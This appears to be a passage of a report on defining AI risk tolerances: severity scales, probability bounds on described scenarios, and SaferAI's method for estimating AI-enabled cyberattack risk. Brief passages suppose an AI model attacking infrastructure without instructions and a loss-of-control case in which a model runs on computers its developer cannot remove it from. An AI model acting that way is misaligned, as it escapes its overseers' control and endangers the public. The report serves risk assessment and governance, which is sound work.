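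A severity scale that covers such harms has to equate them with deaths and dollars. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts using a five-level scale with a column for democratic norms. Election interference is at the second level, "minor", alongside a financial loss of $10,000 to $1 million. An authoritarian takeover is at the fourth level, alongside a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Taken literally, the scale treats the overthrow of a democracy as about as bad as a software failure that costs that much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

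Social disruption, such as riots or a collapse of trust in institutions, has the same problem. Wisakanto and colleagues put large protests with significant economic disruption in the same band as one death or $10 million of damage. The cost of closed shops and extra policing is measurable, but counting only these costs misses that people can also use protests to prevent something worse.

Ranking harms by severity is easier than estimating how severe each one is. *AI Harmonics* (2025) only requires a severity ranking of the groups that AI incidents affect. It combines this ranking with how often each group suffers each kind of harm to measure how concentrated the harm is. The result can help a regulator decide what to work on first, but it can't show whether a model is within a tolerance, because the ranking is the same whether the worst harm is twice or a million times as bad as the next.

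If people can't agree on how to convert the harm to dollars, the company can use a probability bound on the scenario instead. Whoever sets the bound still has to judge how bad the harm would be, but doesn't have to put a dollar value on it.

### Extinction

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, counting only those alive today. At $13.7 million per death, the harm is roughly $110 quadrillion, or a thousand years of the world's current economic output. A model under the $5 million cap could have at most a 1-in-22-billion chance per year of causing extinction, even if it did no other harm.

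The number of lives lost to extinction is far larger if future generations count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw a far greater difference between the two wars, because only the second ends human history. If about 130 million people would otherwise be born each year for another million years, extinction would prevent about 130 trillion births, more than 16,000 times the number of people alive now.

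Some argue that extinction doesn't harm people who never exist, because there is nobody to be worse off. On this view, the loss is the 8 billion deaths and whatever the living would have valued about a human future. Critics respond that the same reasoning would make it acceptable to leave behind a ruined planet if different people were born as a result.

Another reply is to discount the future. At 1% a year, the million years of births count for about 13 billion present lives, because people born more than a few centuries from now count for almost nothing. It is reasonable to discount for the chance that humanity dies out anyway, but a 1% rate would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. Discounting people because they are born later is much harder to defend.

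The severity of extinction ranges from 8 billion lives to more than 100 trillion, depending on whether future people count. If extinction goes into the same sum as fraud and blackouts, that choice will determine the total. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction adds 8,000 expected deaths if only living people count, and another 130 million lost lives if future people do too. It is more practical to give extinction its own limit, expressed as a probability. People with different views on future generations may still disagree about how low that limit should be, but their disagreement won't distort the limit on other harms.

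### Which indirect effects count

Estimates of severity also depend on how many of the indirect consequences the analyst counts. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The American government put the damage at more than $10 billion. An estimate that covered only the original targets in Ukraine would have missed much of the damage.

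Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish direct pathways, in which harm quickly follows a cause such as a security flaw, from systemic pathways, in which AI gradually changes how a society works. In one of their examples of a systemic pathway, a medical AI system makes diagnoses that are biased against some patients. Other hospitals adopt similar systems, doctors come to rely on them, and a whole group of people ends up with worse health. By then the developer, the hospitals and the doctors have all contributed to the harm, and each could blame the others.

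The simplest rule is to count all harm that would not have happened without the AI system. This fits the idea of marginal risk, but it makes the developer responsible for remote consequences that nobody can estimate. Courts in negligence cases often limit liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. That works less well for a risk tolerance, because a developer could exclude a harm by failing to study how it might happen. Whoever sets the tolerance can instead list the kinds of harm it includes and specify how many causal steps the analysis should follow, and for how long. For the blackout, the tolerance might include lost production and deaths during the outage and the following year, but not the effect on the next election.

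Indirect effects are also easy to count twice. The expert survey has separate entries for weapons and cyberattacks, for dangerous AI capabilities, and for competition between developers. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competition causes harm largely by making such events more likely, so a sum over all three entries could include the same deaths three times. An analyst can prevent this by recording only the final harm, and recording it once, however many causes led to it.

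A tolerance for harm should count what fraud victims lose, without subtracting what the criminals gain. When criminals steal $2 million, an economist who adds up everyone's wealth might record no loss, because the criminals now have the money.

### Severity classes

Many risk assessments avoid precise measurement by sorting harms into classes, such as "minor" or "catastrophic". A large example is the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which MIT and the University of Queensland ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed every round. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, but experts rated severity only where they had relevant knowledge, so 34 to 163 people qualified to rate each risk.

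For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five classes of harm over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario and for one in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why, and could revise their answers.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than one million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. With pragmatic mitigations, the average stayed above 10% for five risks (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power) and was at least 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief and caution that specialists who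 volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

The survey also reduces each distribution to an average between 1 and 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page that charts the results, illustrates the calculation with a risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Multiplying each chance by its class number, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and adding the results gives a score of 2.55. A risk with chances of 20%, 30%, 25%, 25% and 0% also scores 2.55, although it has no chance of catastrophic harm. The chart's other axis shows the chance of substantial or worse harm, which is 50% for both, so the two risks would appear at the same point.

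The average fails because it treats each step between classes as equal. On the survey's scale, substantial harm means 1 to 99 deaths, severe harm 100 to a million, and catastrophic harm more than a million. Suppose a typical substantial harm kills ten people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 10 million. Then the first risk has about 500,000 expected deaths and the second about 2,500.

The real results show the same effect on a smaller scale. Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities and false information had nearly equal average scores, 3.49 and 3.44. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports both the averages and these probabilities, and the probabilities are much more useful for setting or checking a tolerance.

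The classes also lose information. The top class includes both a disaster with just over a million deaths and human extinction, which differ by a factor of 8,000 in deaths even if future people don't count. An accident that severely injured a million people without killing anyone would be "minor" in the column for physical harm. A financial loss of $50 billion has no class, because Saeri and colleagues raised the lower limit for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test and left the class below unchanged. MIT FutureTech explains that experts were to use the highest class that applies if an event does several kinds of harm, so a blackout that killed 50 people could get the same rating as one that killed nobody.

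Wisakanto and colleagues use six severity bands, with lower limits of 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. They make the steps grow from a factor of 20 to a factor of 143 because they expect larger harms to spread further through society. Their likelihood bands mostly go up by factors of ten. The top severity band separates the worst disasters much better than the survey's top class does. In most bands, the lower limit in dollars is $10 million times the lower limit in deaths, which implies a value of $10 million per statistical life. In the top band, however, $400 trillion corresponds to 500 million deaths, or only $800,000 per death.

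A table then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The levels follow expected deaths fairly well. For example, when expected deaths are calculated from the lower limits of the bands, level 4 covers risks with between 0.01 and 0.4 expected deaths. But the bands are so wide that a risk in the fifth severity band with a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 gets level 7 whether it means 3,500 expected deaths or 5 million.

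Wisakanto and colleagues combine scenarios by taking the highest risk level rather than the average, so many trivial scenarios don't lower the result when one is serious. But ten scenarios at level 6 get the same result as one, even though together they are about ten times as dangerous.

Severity classes work better in a tolerance if nobody averages them or converts them into points. A company could cap the chance of "severe or worse" harm at 1% over five years and the chance of "catastrophic" harm at 0.01%, which would give it two exceedance bounds. Some AI laws set a similar threshold as a minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. The company would still have to close gaps between classes, like the one between $10 billion and $100 billion, or a model that could cause $50 billion of damage might not fall under the stricter limit.

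## Writing a probability bound on a described scenario

A company that can't express a harm in deaths or dollars can describe it in words and cap its probability. For example, Campos and colleagues suggest a cap of a "10% chance per year that an LLM enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure" (an LLM is a large language model). That amounts to about a 65% chance over ten years, but they use the figure only as an illustration and don't argue for it.

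People need to know what the event is before they can judge whether 10% is too high. Suppose a company asks two experts how likely a loosely described event is. One imagines a water pump that stops for an hour and answers 60%, while the other imagines a national blackout and answers 0.5%. They may agree completely about the model's dangers, but the average of their answers isn't the probability of either event.

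### The parts of a scenario bound

A usable bound has to specify nine things. The example gives a clear answer for only one of them, the probability:

| Part | Wording in the example | What people could disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "an actor" | Whether an AI system acting by itself counts |
| Act | none | Whether accidents count or only attacks |
| Minimum outcome | "damage" | Whether a plant that stops for an hour is damaged |
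| Part played by the AI | "enables" | Whether saving the attackers a week of work is enough |
| Systems covered | "an LLM" | Whether this means one company's models or everyone's |
| Period | "per year" | Whether the year is that of the model's use or of the damage |
| Place | none | Whether damage abroad counts |
| Probability | "10%" | Nothing |
| Confidence | none | Whether a best guess is good enough |

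Forecasters have a lot of practice with this problem, because people who compete to predict an event have to agree afterwards on whether it happened. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting competition website Metaculus, recommends asking if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event will occur, a test that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made popular among forecasters. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails this test because countries now rarely declare war and often call their wars something else. The infrastructure example fails for similar reasons.

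Some developers' policies are even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for ruling out risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and for promising to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level.

### Rewriting the example

The hardest word to apply in the example is "damage", because judges could disagree about whether a plant that was shut down but not broken counts as damaged. In late July 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. In the town of Braham, they shut down the well and treatment plant until operators restored service, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Other towns kept the water running by hand, and officials said it stayed safe to drink. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026)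 describes a similar case in Britain, where hackers reportedly caused a power plant to shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider supply.

If the company mainly wants to prevent people from losing essential services, the bound can count only events in which at least 10,000 people lose their electricity, gas or drinking water for 24 hours or longer. Braham has fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, so its shutdown wouldn't count, and neither would the British one. Precautionary notices are a borderline case. Sabin reports that officials in some American towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution, and the bound could treat this as a loss of drinking water only if tests find contamination. Listing the services is better than using the phrase "critical infrastructure", because the US government's list of critical sectors includes commercial facilities such as hotels and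 casinos.

The choice of outcome also affects whether 10% a year is a sensible limit. A developer would struggle to stay under it if any brief stoppage counts, but most people would consider it reckless if only a national blackout counts.

"Enables" is almost as difficult to define. Between December 2025 and February 2026, hackers broke into the office computers of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, then tried and failed to reach the systems that control the water. Dragos, an industrial security firm, found that they had used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write malicious tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026). The hackers seemed to have no experience of attacking such control systems. But the AI models they used provided no new techniques and only made public ones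 much faster to use, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. If the attack had succeeded, reasonable judges could have disagreed about whether Claude enabled it.

Koessler and colleagues suggest borrowing the "but-for" test from law, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. Even Tetlock's clairvoyant couldn't answer this, because seeing the future doesn't show what would have happened without Claude. The hackers might have broken in another way a month later, or they might have given up.

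It is easier to establish what the attackers used a model for. The bound could count an attack if they used a model to find the target, to write or adapt code, or to choose the commands they sent to the equipment. Investigators can often determine this from the developer's logs and from files left on the victim's computers. In the Mexican case, Dragos examined 350 pieces of such evidence, most of them scripts written by AI. OpenAI told the magazine that the hackers had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise stolen data. If that is correct, a successful attack would have counted under a bound for Anthropic's models but not under one for OpenAI's.

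Once most hackers use language models for most of their work, this test will count many attacks that would have happened anyway. A company that wants to limit only marginal risk can leave the AI out of the description and cap the increase in probability instead. For example, it could require that its models add no more than two percentage points to the yearly chance that anyone carries out such an attack. Judges then only have to decide whether the attack happened, and the analyst has to estimate how likely it would be without the models.

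That version fails for events that are already nearly certain. If at least one attack of this kind would happen in 99 years out of 100 without AI, the models can add at most one percentage point to the probability, even if they make attacks ten times as frequent. Minor disruption may already be that common. In April 2026, American agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran had disrupted organisations in several infrastructure sectors and caused some financial losses (The Washington Times, 2026). For frequent events, the company should cap the expected number per year or raise the minimum outcome.

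"An LLM" could mean any developer's model. That makes sense for a limit that a government sets because, as *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out, society accepts the risk from all companies collectively. A single company can only commit to a limit on its own models, which should include stolen copies and versions that others have modified. The "actor" should include an AI system that attacks without instructions. A separate bound is better for accidents, such as an AI system at a power plant switching off the wrong line, because preventing them takes different safeguards.

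The last part is confidence. Suppose the company is 80% sure that its safeguards work, and the yearly probability of an attack is 2% if they do and 30% if they don't. The average is 7.6%, which is below the 10% cap, but the company is only 80% confident that the probability is below 10%. If the bound required 90% confidence, the company would have to test the safeguards further. This requirement shouldn't replace the cap on the average, because if the company were 90% confident that the probability was 10%, and otherwise thought an attack certain, the average would be 19%.

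With all these changes, the bound becomes:

> "Averaged over the company's uncertainty, the probability that at least one attack of the following kind begins in 2027 must not exceed 10%, and the company must be at least 90% confident that the probability is no higher than 10%. In such an attack, a person, group, government or AI system interferes without permission with computers or control equipment anywhere in the world, and as a result at least 10,000 people lose their electricity, gas or drinking water for 24 hours or longer. The attacker is one of the company's models, or uses one to find the target, write or adapt code, or choose commands. Stolen and modified copies count as the company's models."

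### Who decides whether it happened

Even a carefully worded scenario can be misjudged if the wrong evidence is used to decide whether it happened. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil describes a betting market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment, so the market was settled as though the launch had not happened.

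A scenario bound that required a government to name the attackers could fail in the same way. Officials had not publicly attributed the Minnesota attacks when WaterWorld described them, and governments often have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against making an outcome depend on whether somebody says particular words, because a person under pressure will choose vaguer ones. It is safer to accept any credible evidence and set a deadline for the decision, perhaps two years after the period ends.

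Metaculus doesn't let the author of a question decide its outcome. Similarly, a company that writes its own bound shouldn't decide whether the scenario has occurred. It could appoint three outside investigators and give them access to its logs, because without the logs they often couldn't tell which model attackers had used.

Gil notes that precise wording also has a disadvantage, because the judge must follow it even when it departs from the question's purpose. Looser wording lets a trusted judge follow the purpose, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event. Experts estimating a model's risk would face the same problem, so a risk tolerance should rely on a judge's discretion only for cases that nobody foresaw.

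A company can test a draft by asking two people who had no part in writing it to classify a dozen real and invented incidents, then comparing their answers. Gil mentions that Polymarket, a prediction market, pays people hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in its questions, which would be a small expense for an AI developer. The incidents should include some that the company would consider intolerable. The Minnesota, British and Mexican attacks all fall outside the rewritten bound, and a company could easily choose a minimum outcome in order to exclude such attacks.

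Even if the judges agree that an attack happened, that doesn't show that the company exceeded its limit. A company exactly at the limit of 10% a year would have such an attack in about one year in ten, and a company whose true probability was 30% would still have none in 70% of years. The decision to release a model therefore has to be based on the estimate made beforehand, and a precise description ensures that everyone contributing to the estimate is thinking of the same event.

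### Descriptions that are too narrow

Adding a condition to a scenario can only lower its probability. Suppose the chance of the rewritten attack is 12% a year, so the model fails. The company then limits the description to attacks by terrorists, who account for 30% of that probability. It adds that the target must be an electricity grid (40% of those cases) and that the grid must be in the United States (25% of what is left). The probability is now 12% × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.36%. The model passes easily, although it is as dangerous as before.

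A committee can make a scenario too narrow without meaning to. If it wants to be concrete, it will tend to write a detailed story, which is easier to picture than a general category. People also often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A bound on a narrow scenario can therefore look demanding even though it covers very little of the risk.

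The forum post *systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* gives the example of a question about whether Democrats will pass a particular numbered bill with 51 votes in the Senate. The question is clear, but the answer will be "no" if Congress passes the same measures as part of another bill, even though the person asking presumably wanted to know whether the measures would pass.

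The company can find unnecessary conditions by asking, for each condition in the description, whether it would accept the harm if that condition were different. A blackout caused by a criminal gang is no better than one caused by terrorists, so the description doesn't need the word "terrorists". It does need some minimum duration, because a blackout that lasts ten seconds is much better than one that lasts a day.

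The company can still choose the minimum badly. Under the rewritten bound, an attack that left 9,000 people without water for a month wouldn't count. Multiplying people by days would fix this, since that attack comes to 270,000 person-days and the smallest attack that counts now comes to 10,000. But a power cut that affects ten million people for a minute and a half also comes to about 10,000 person-days, so the company would have to keep a minimum duration of perhaps an hour.

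### Scenarios that nobody listed

A bound on infrastructure attacks doesn't cover biological weapons, however well a company writes it. Adding bounds for other scenarios helps, but a list of separate limits doesn't limit the total risk. If a company has fifty independent scenarios, each with a 1% yearly probability, the chance that at least one happens is about 40% a year. A company could even make a failing model pass by splitting one scenario into several that each fall under the limit.

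Caputo and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to map every way a general-purpose system could cause harm, and they recommend starting with a core set of representative scenarios. These should cover misuse, failed safeguards, effects on society as a whole, and unexpected interactions between systems. But in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that public examples of AI risk scenarios tend to concentrate on a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

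The remedy is to set bounds on broad classes of scenario and add a limit on the chance that at least one serious event of any kind happens. A developer might allow a 0.5% chance per year of attacks on essential services, 0.1% for biological weapons and 0.1% for loss of control, with a limit of 1% for all serious events together. The three classes total at most 0.7%, which leaves at least 0.3% for events outside them.

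Adding the classes in this way is safe even if nobody knows how they are connected, because the probability that at least one of the events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. It is lower if some of the events can happen in the same year, for example if one stolen model leads to both a cyberattack and a biological attack.

The class of unlisted events also needs a description, or nobody could judge whether one had happened. The simplest description sets a minimum harm, whatever the route, such as "the company's models contribute to 1,000 or more deaths". For harms that have a unit, this turns the limit on the union into an exceedance bound. For harms that don't, the company has to describe the outcome in words and leave the route open. For loss of control, it could write "one of the company's models runs for more than a day on computers from which the company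 cannot remove it".

### Where on the path to harm to place the event

Loss of control can happen long before anyone is hurt, so a company has to choose how early in the scenario to set its limit. The same choice arises for every scenario. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a terrorist group steals a model, uses it to plan a biological weapon, then develops and releases the weapon, and people die. A company could cap the probability of any of these events. They note that the probability of an earlier event is usually easier to estimate, but that it is harder to decide what the limit for that event should be.

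If people can only come to harm by this path, the probability of harm is the probability of the earlier event multiplied by the chance that harm follows from it:

P(harm) = P(event) × P(harm given event)

With invented figures for the terrorist group, the path looks like this:

| Event | Probability per year | Chance that mass deaths follow |
|---|---|---|
| The group steals the model | 5% | 0.2% |
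| It plans a weapon with the model's help | 0.5% | 2% |
| It develops a working weapon | 0.05% | 20% |
| It releases the weapon | 0.025% | 40% |
| Mass deaths | 0.01% | 100% |

The two figures in every row multiply to 0.01%. A company that would accept a 0.01% yearly chance of mass deaths could therefore set its limit at 5% for theft or at 0.05% for a working weapon.

The company can study theft fairly directly, by hiring people to try to break in and by looking at how often hackers have stolen secrets from similar companies. But to derive the 5% limit, it must also know that 0.2% of thefts would lead to mass deaths. If the true figure is 2%, the limit on theft should be 0.5%, and if it is 0.02%, the limit could be as high as 50%. The uncertainty about terrorists and biology is the same as before, but it now affects the limit instead of the estimate. It is also less visible, because a reader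 who sees "at most a 5% chance of theft" can't tell what the company assumed about the later steps.

Those assumptions also go out of date. If the company's next model is twice as useful for making weapons, the chance that deaths follow from a theft might double, and an unchanged 5% limit on theft would allow twice the risk of mass deaths. A limit on deaths stays equally strict whatever the model can do.

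The probabilities for later steps also have to apply to the groups that completed the earlier ones. A group that can steal a model from a well-defended company is probably richer and more skilled than most terrorist groups, and so more likely to succeed in making a weapon. An analyst who used an average group's success rate would underestimate the risk. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

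A further problem is that people may come to harm without the earlier event. Terrorists could skip the theft and trick the public version of the model into helping them. The full formula has a second term for this:

P(harm) = P(event) × P(harm given event) + P(no event) × P(harm given no event)

If the yearly chance of mass deaths without a theft is 0.02%, the total is about 0.029%, and roughly two thirds of that risk doesn't involve theft. A company could therefore meet its limit on theft every year while leaving most of the risk uncovered. The limit works better on an event that must happen on every route to mass deaths. For biological attacks, that event is the development of a working weapon, whether the group stole the model, got around its safeguards or downloaded it legally.

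Even an event that is easy to record may not show how much harm occurred. In another example, Campos and colleagues ask which tasks a model would have to succeed at to raise by ten percentage points the probability that a cybercrime group gets malware into a large American company in the S&P 500. Security teams would often notice such an intrusion, but the damage could range from an afternoon's lost work to hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Defining the event to include a minimum outcome, such as a week's halt in the company's operations, would tie it more closely to harm and make a probability limit easier to choose.

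Companies can set limits at more than one point in a scenario. Caputo and colleagues suggest treating the full scenario as the highest level of risk and a partial occurrence as a lower one. A developer could cap the chance of mass deaths and also set limits on theft and weapon development. The earlier events happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. The Mexican attack, for instance, would count as an attempt to reach a utility's control systems with a model's help. If a developer recorded fifty such attempts and five succeeded, it could roughly estimate the chance of success and use that estimate to correct its limit on attempts.

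## Estimating the risk to compare with the tolerance

Either form of tolerance needs a risk estimate to compare with it, and AI has so far caused too few serious harms for anyone to calculate that estimate from past incidents. In December 2025, SaferAI published a six-step method by Murray and colleagues for producing one. They choose scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the factors for a world without AI, pick test results that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how those abilities would change each factor, and combine the answers by computer simulation. So far they have applied the method in depth only to cyberattacks, but they expect it to work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

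### The six steps

The analyst first chooses scenarios. A cyber scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and SaferAI's starting lists allow 560 combinations. The analyst drops unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favours attacks that have been common or that AI is likely to make easier. Murray and colleagues admit that this biases the selection towards familiar attacks. They think the bias is tolerable over twelve months because wholly new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk in that time.

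The second step is to split each scenario into attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. The chance of success usually needs splitting further. Suppose an attacker has to get into a network (40%), run malicious code (50%), gain an administrator's privileges (25%) and encrypt the files (40%). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have worked, the attempt succeeds 2% of the time. An AI model that helped only with the third step, raising its chance of success from 25% to 37.5%, would raise the overall chance to 3%.

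Splitting a scenario into narrow steps makes each step easier to estimate, but each split leaves out some route that a real attacker could take. Two experts may also have different routes in mind when they answer, in which case their combined estimate doesn't match any attack that could happen.

Third, the analyst uses past cases, police reports and security firms' data to estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. A specialist then reviews the figures. To test this review, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

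The fourth step is to pick key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for risk. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without an AI model, is more informative about that model but costs far more, and its results go out of date when the next model appears. A benchmark has to be hard enough that the best models still fail much of it, or it can't distinguish between them.

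In the fifth step, experts connect the indicators to the factors. For each of about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate how likely attackers are to complete a given step of the attack if they have a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Each expert answers alone, discusses the answers with the group, and then answers again.

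The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw uses only one expert's ranges, so that a pessimist's high figures stay together. The result is a spread of possible values for the expected annual loss.

### A worked estimate

Here is an invented case with one scenario:

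| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $12 million | 1.2 |
| Expected annual loss | $40 million | $129.6 million | 3.24 |

The AI model adds $89.6 million a year to the loss. No factor rises by more than half, but the loss more than triples because the increases compound.

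Checking a scenario bound requires an estimate of every factor except the damage. The first three rows give an average of 4 successful attacks a year without AI and 10.8 with it. At least one success is almost certain either way, so a useful bound has to cover a rarer event. Suppose it covers attacks that cause a long regional blackout, and one in 1,000 successful attacks does so. The yearly probability then rises from 0.4% to about 1.1%, so the model fails a limit of 1%. Evaluators would still have to justify the one-in-1,000 estimate, although they wouldn't have to put a price on a blackout.

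If the company has a product-form tolerance of $100 million in added damage per year, the model passes on the average estimate of $89.6 million. But the four figures for attackers with AI are uncertain. Suppose each is the mean of a log-normal distribution, with a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of about 1.6 of the median. If the errors are independent, the expected loss with AI has a 90% range from roughly $40 million, which would mean no increase, to $290 million. At the 95th percentile, the model adds about $250 million, so it fails if the company must be 95% confident of staying within the tolerance.

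The result depends heavily on whether the errors in the four factors are independent. If whatever makes one factor higher than expected raises the other three too, the large values multiply each other. With perfectly correlated errors, the average loss with AI rises to about $222 million, and the model fails even when judged by its average loss. Drawing from one expert at a time captures the correlation that comes from experts being generally optimistic or pessimistic, but misses the correlation within a single expert's beliefs. For example, Murray and colleagues mention that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to work, and that their models leave this out.

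All of these figures describe the average loss. For an exceedance bound, the simulation would also have to draw the number of successful attacks in each year and the damage from each. SaferAI's simulation doesn't do this, and Murray and colleagues expect it to underestimate the total risk when losses are heavy-tailed.

A single scenario is also only part of what a tolerance covers. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how the scenario relates to the broader category it represents and lowering the limit to match. If attacks like the one in the table made up a tenth of the damage the $100 million was meant to cover, the limit for them would be $10 million, and the model would far exceed it.

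### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI tried out the method in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which contains nine risk models. The attackers range from an amateur who sends fake invoices to a leading state's top cyber unit stealing weapons designs. The other seven models cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, floods of traffic that knock a website offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity utilities.

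The study uses two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. For each scenario, the analysts estimated the expected annual damage with no AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with a hypothetical model that can do all the tasks in both benchmarks.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model has ten factors and each benchmark contributed five tasks, so a full set of answers was 50 estimates per expert, with reasons and ranges. The experts gave their estimates in two rounds, and people with a strong forecasting record led a discussion in between. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

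The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the ransom, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit. But the experts also disagreed about how criminals would behave. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware gangs, because the main obstacle isn't technical. For instance, the LockBit group asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without such a group, using old ransomware code. Some thought each attacker would make more attempts because AI would save them hours of work, while others doubted that gangs would want the extra attention from the police.

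Not all the answers were careful. One expert gave a figure for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every level of ability.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten. A company could therefore pass or fail the same tolerance depending on which kind of expert it used.

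With the AI of October 2025, the estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for the amateur with the fake invoices. The estimates were higher still with both benchmarks saturated. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a company that tested only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss much of the effect.

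In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of that time might hinder a skilled attacker. But Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in the ranges. Suppose the most likely ransom without AI is $1 million, but a few enormous ransoms bring the average to $2 million. A simulated expert who answers $1.2 million, with a narrow range, has raised the best guess but cut the average by 40%. This flaw probably explains at least part of the fall.

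Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models rely on simulated experts and on the assumptions that defenders don't improve their defences and that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. The first assumption makes the risk look larger than it probably is, and so does the second if a developer's safeguards work. Comparisons between scenarios and between factors are more useful, for example when deciding what to test next.

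The AI capabilities assumed in the study are also out of date. Its "state of the art" was one model that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and another that scored 12.5% on BountyBench. The evaluator METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% chance of completing a task of about three and a half hours. By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the longest its tasks can reliably measure. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its framework. These tests differ from the study's, so they don't show which BountyBench tasks the new models can do. But anyone using the study today should probably start from its estimates for saturated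 benchmarks, about which the human experts were least certain.

### Asking for the total instead

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote Campos and colleagues' framework, doubts that the multiplication helps. He guessed on the forum LessWrong that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described the AI model to them in detail and asked directly how much damage to expect.

His main reason is that the factors affect each other. If AI makes an attack very profitable, many more criminals will attempt it. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will already have been hit. In the invented case, if higher profits attracted 120 attackers instead of 60, the expected loss would be $259 million rather than $129.6 million. If there were still 60 attackers but better defences brought the success rate back down to 2%, it would be $86 million. People can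 take such effects into account when asked to estimate the total, but not when asked about only one step of an attack.

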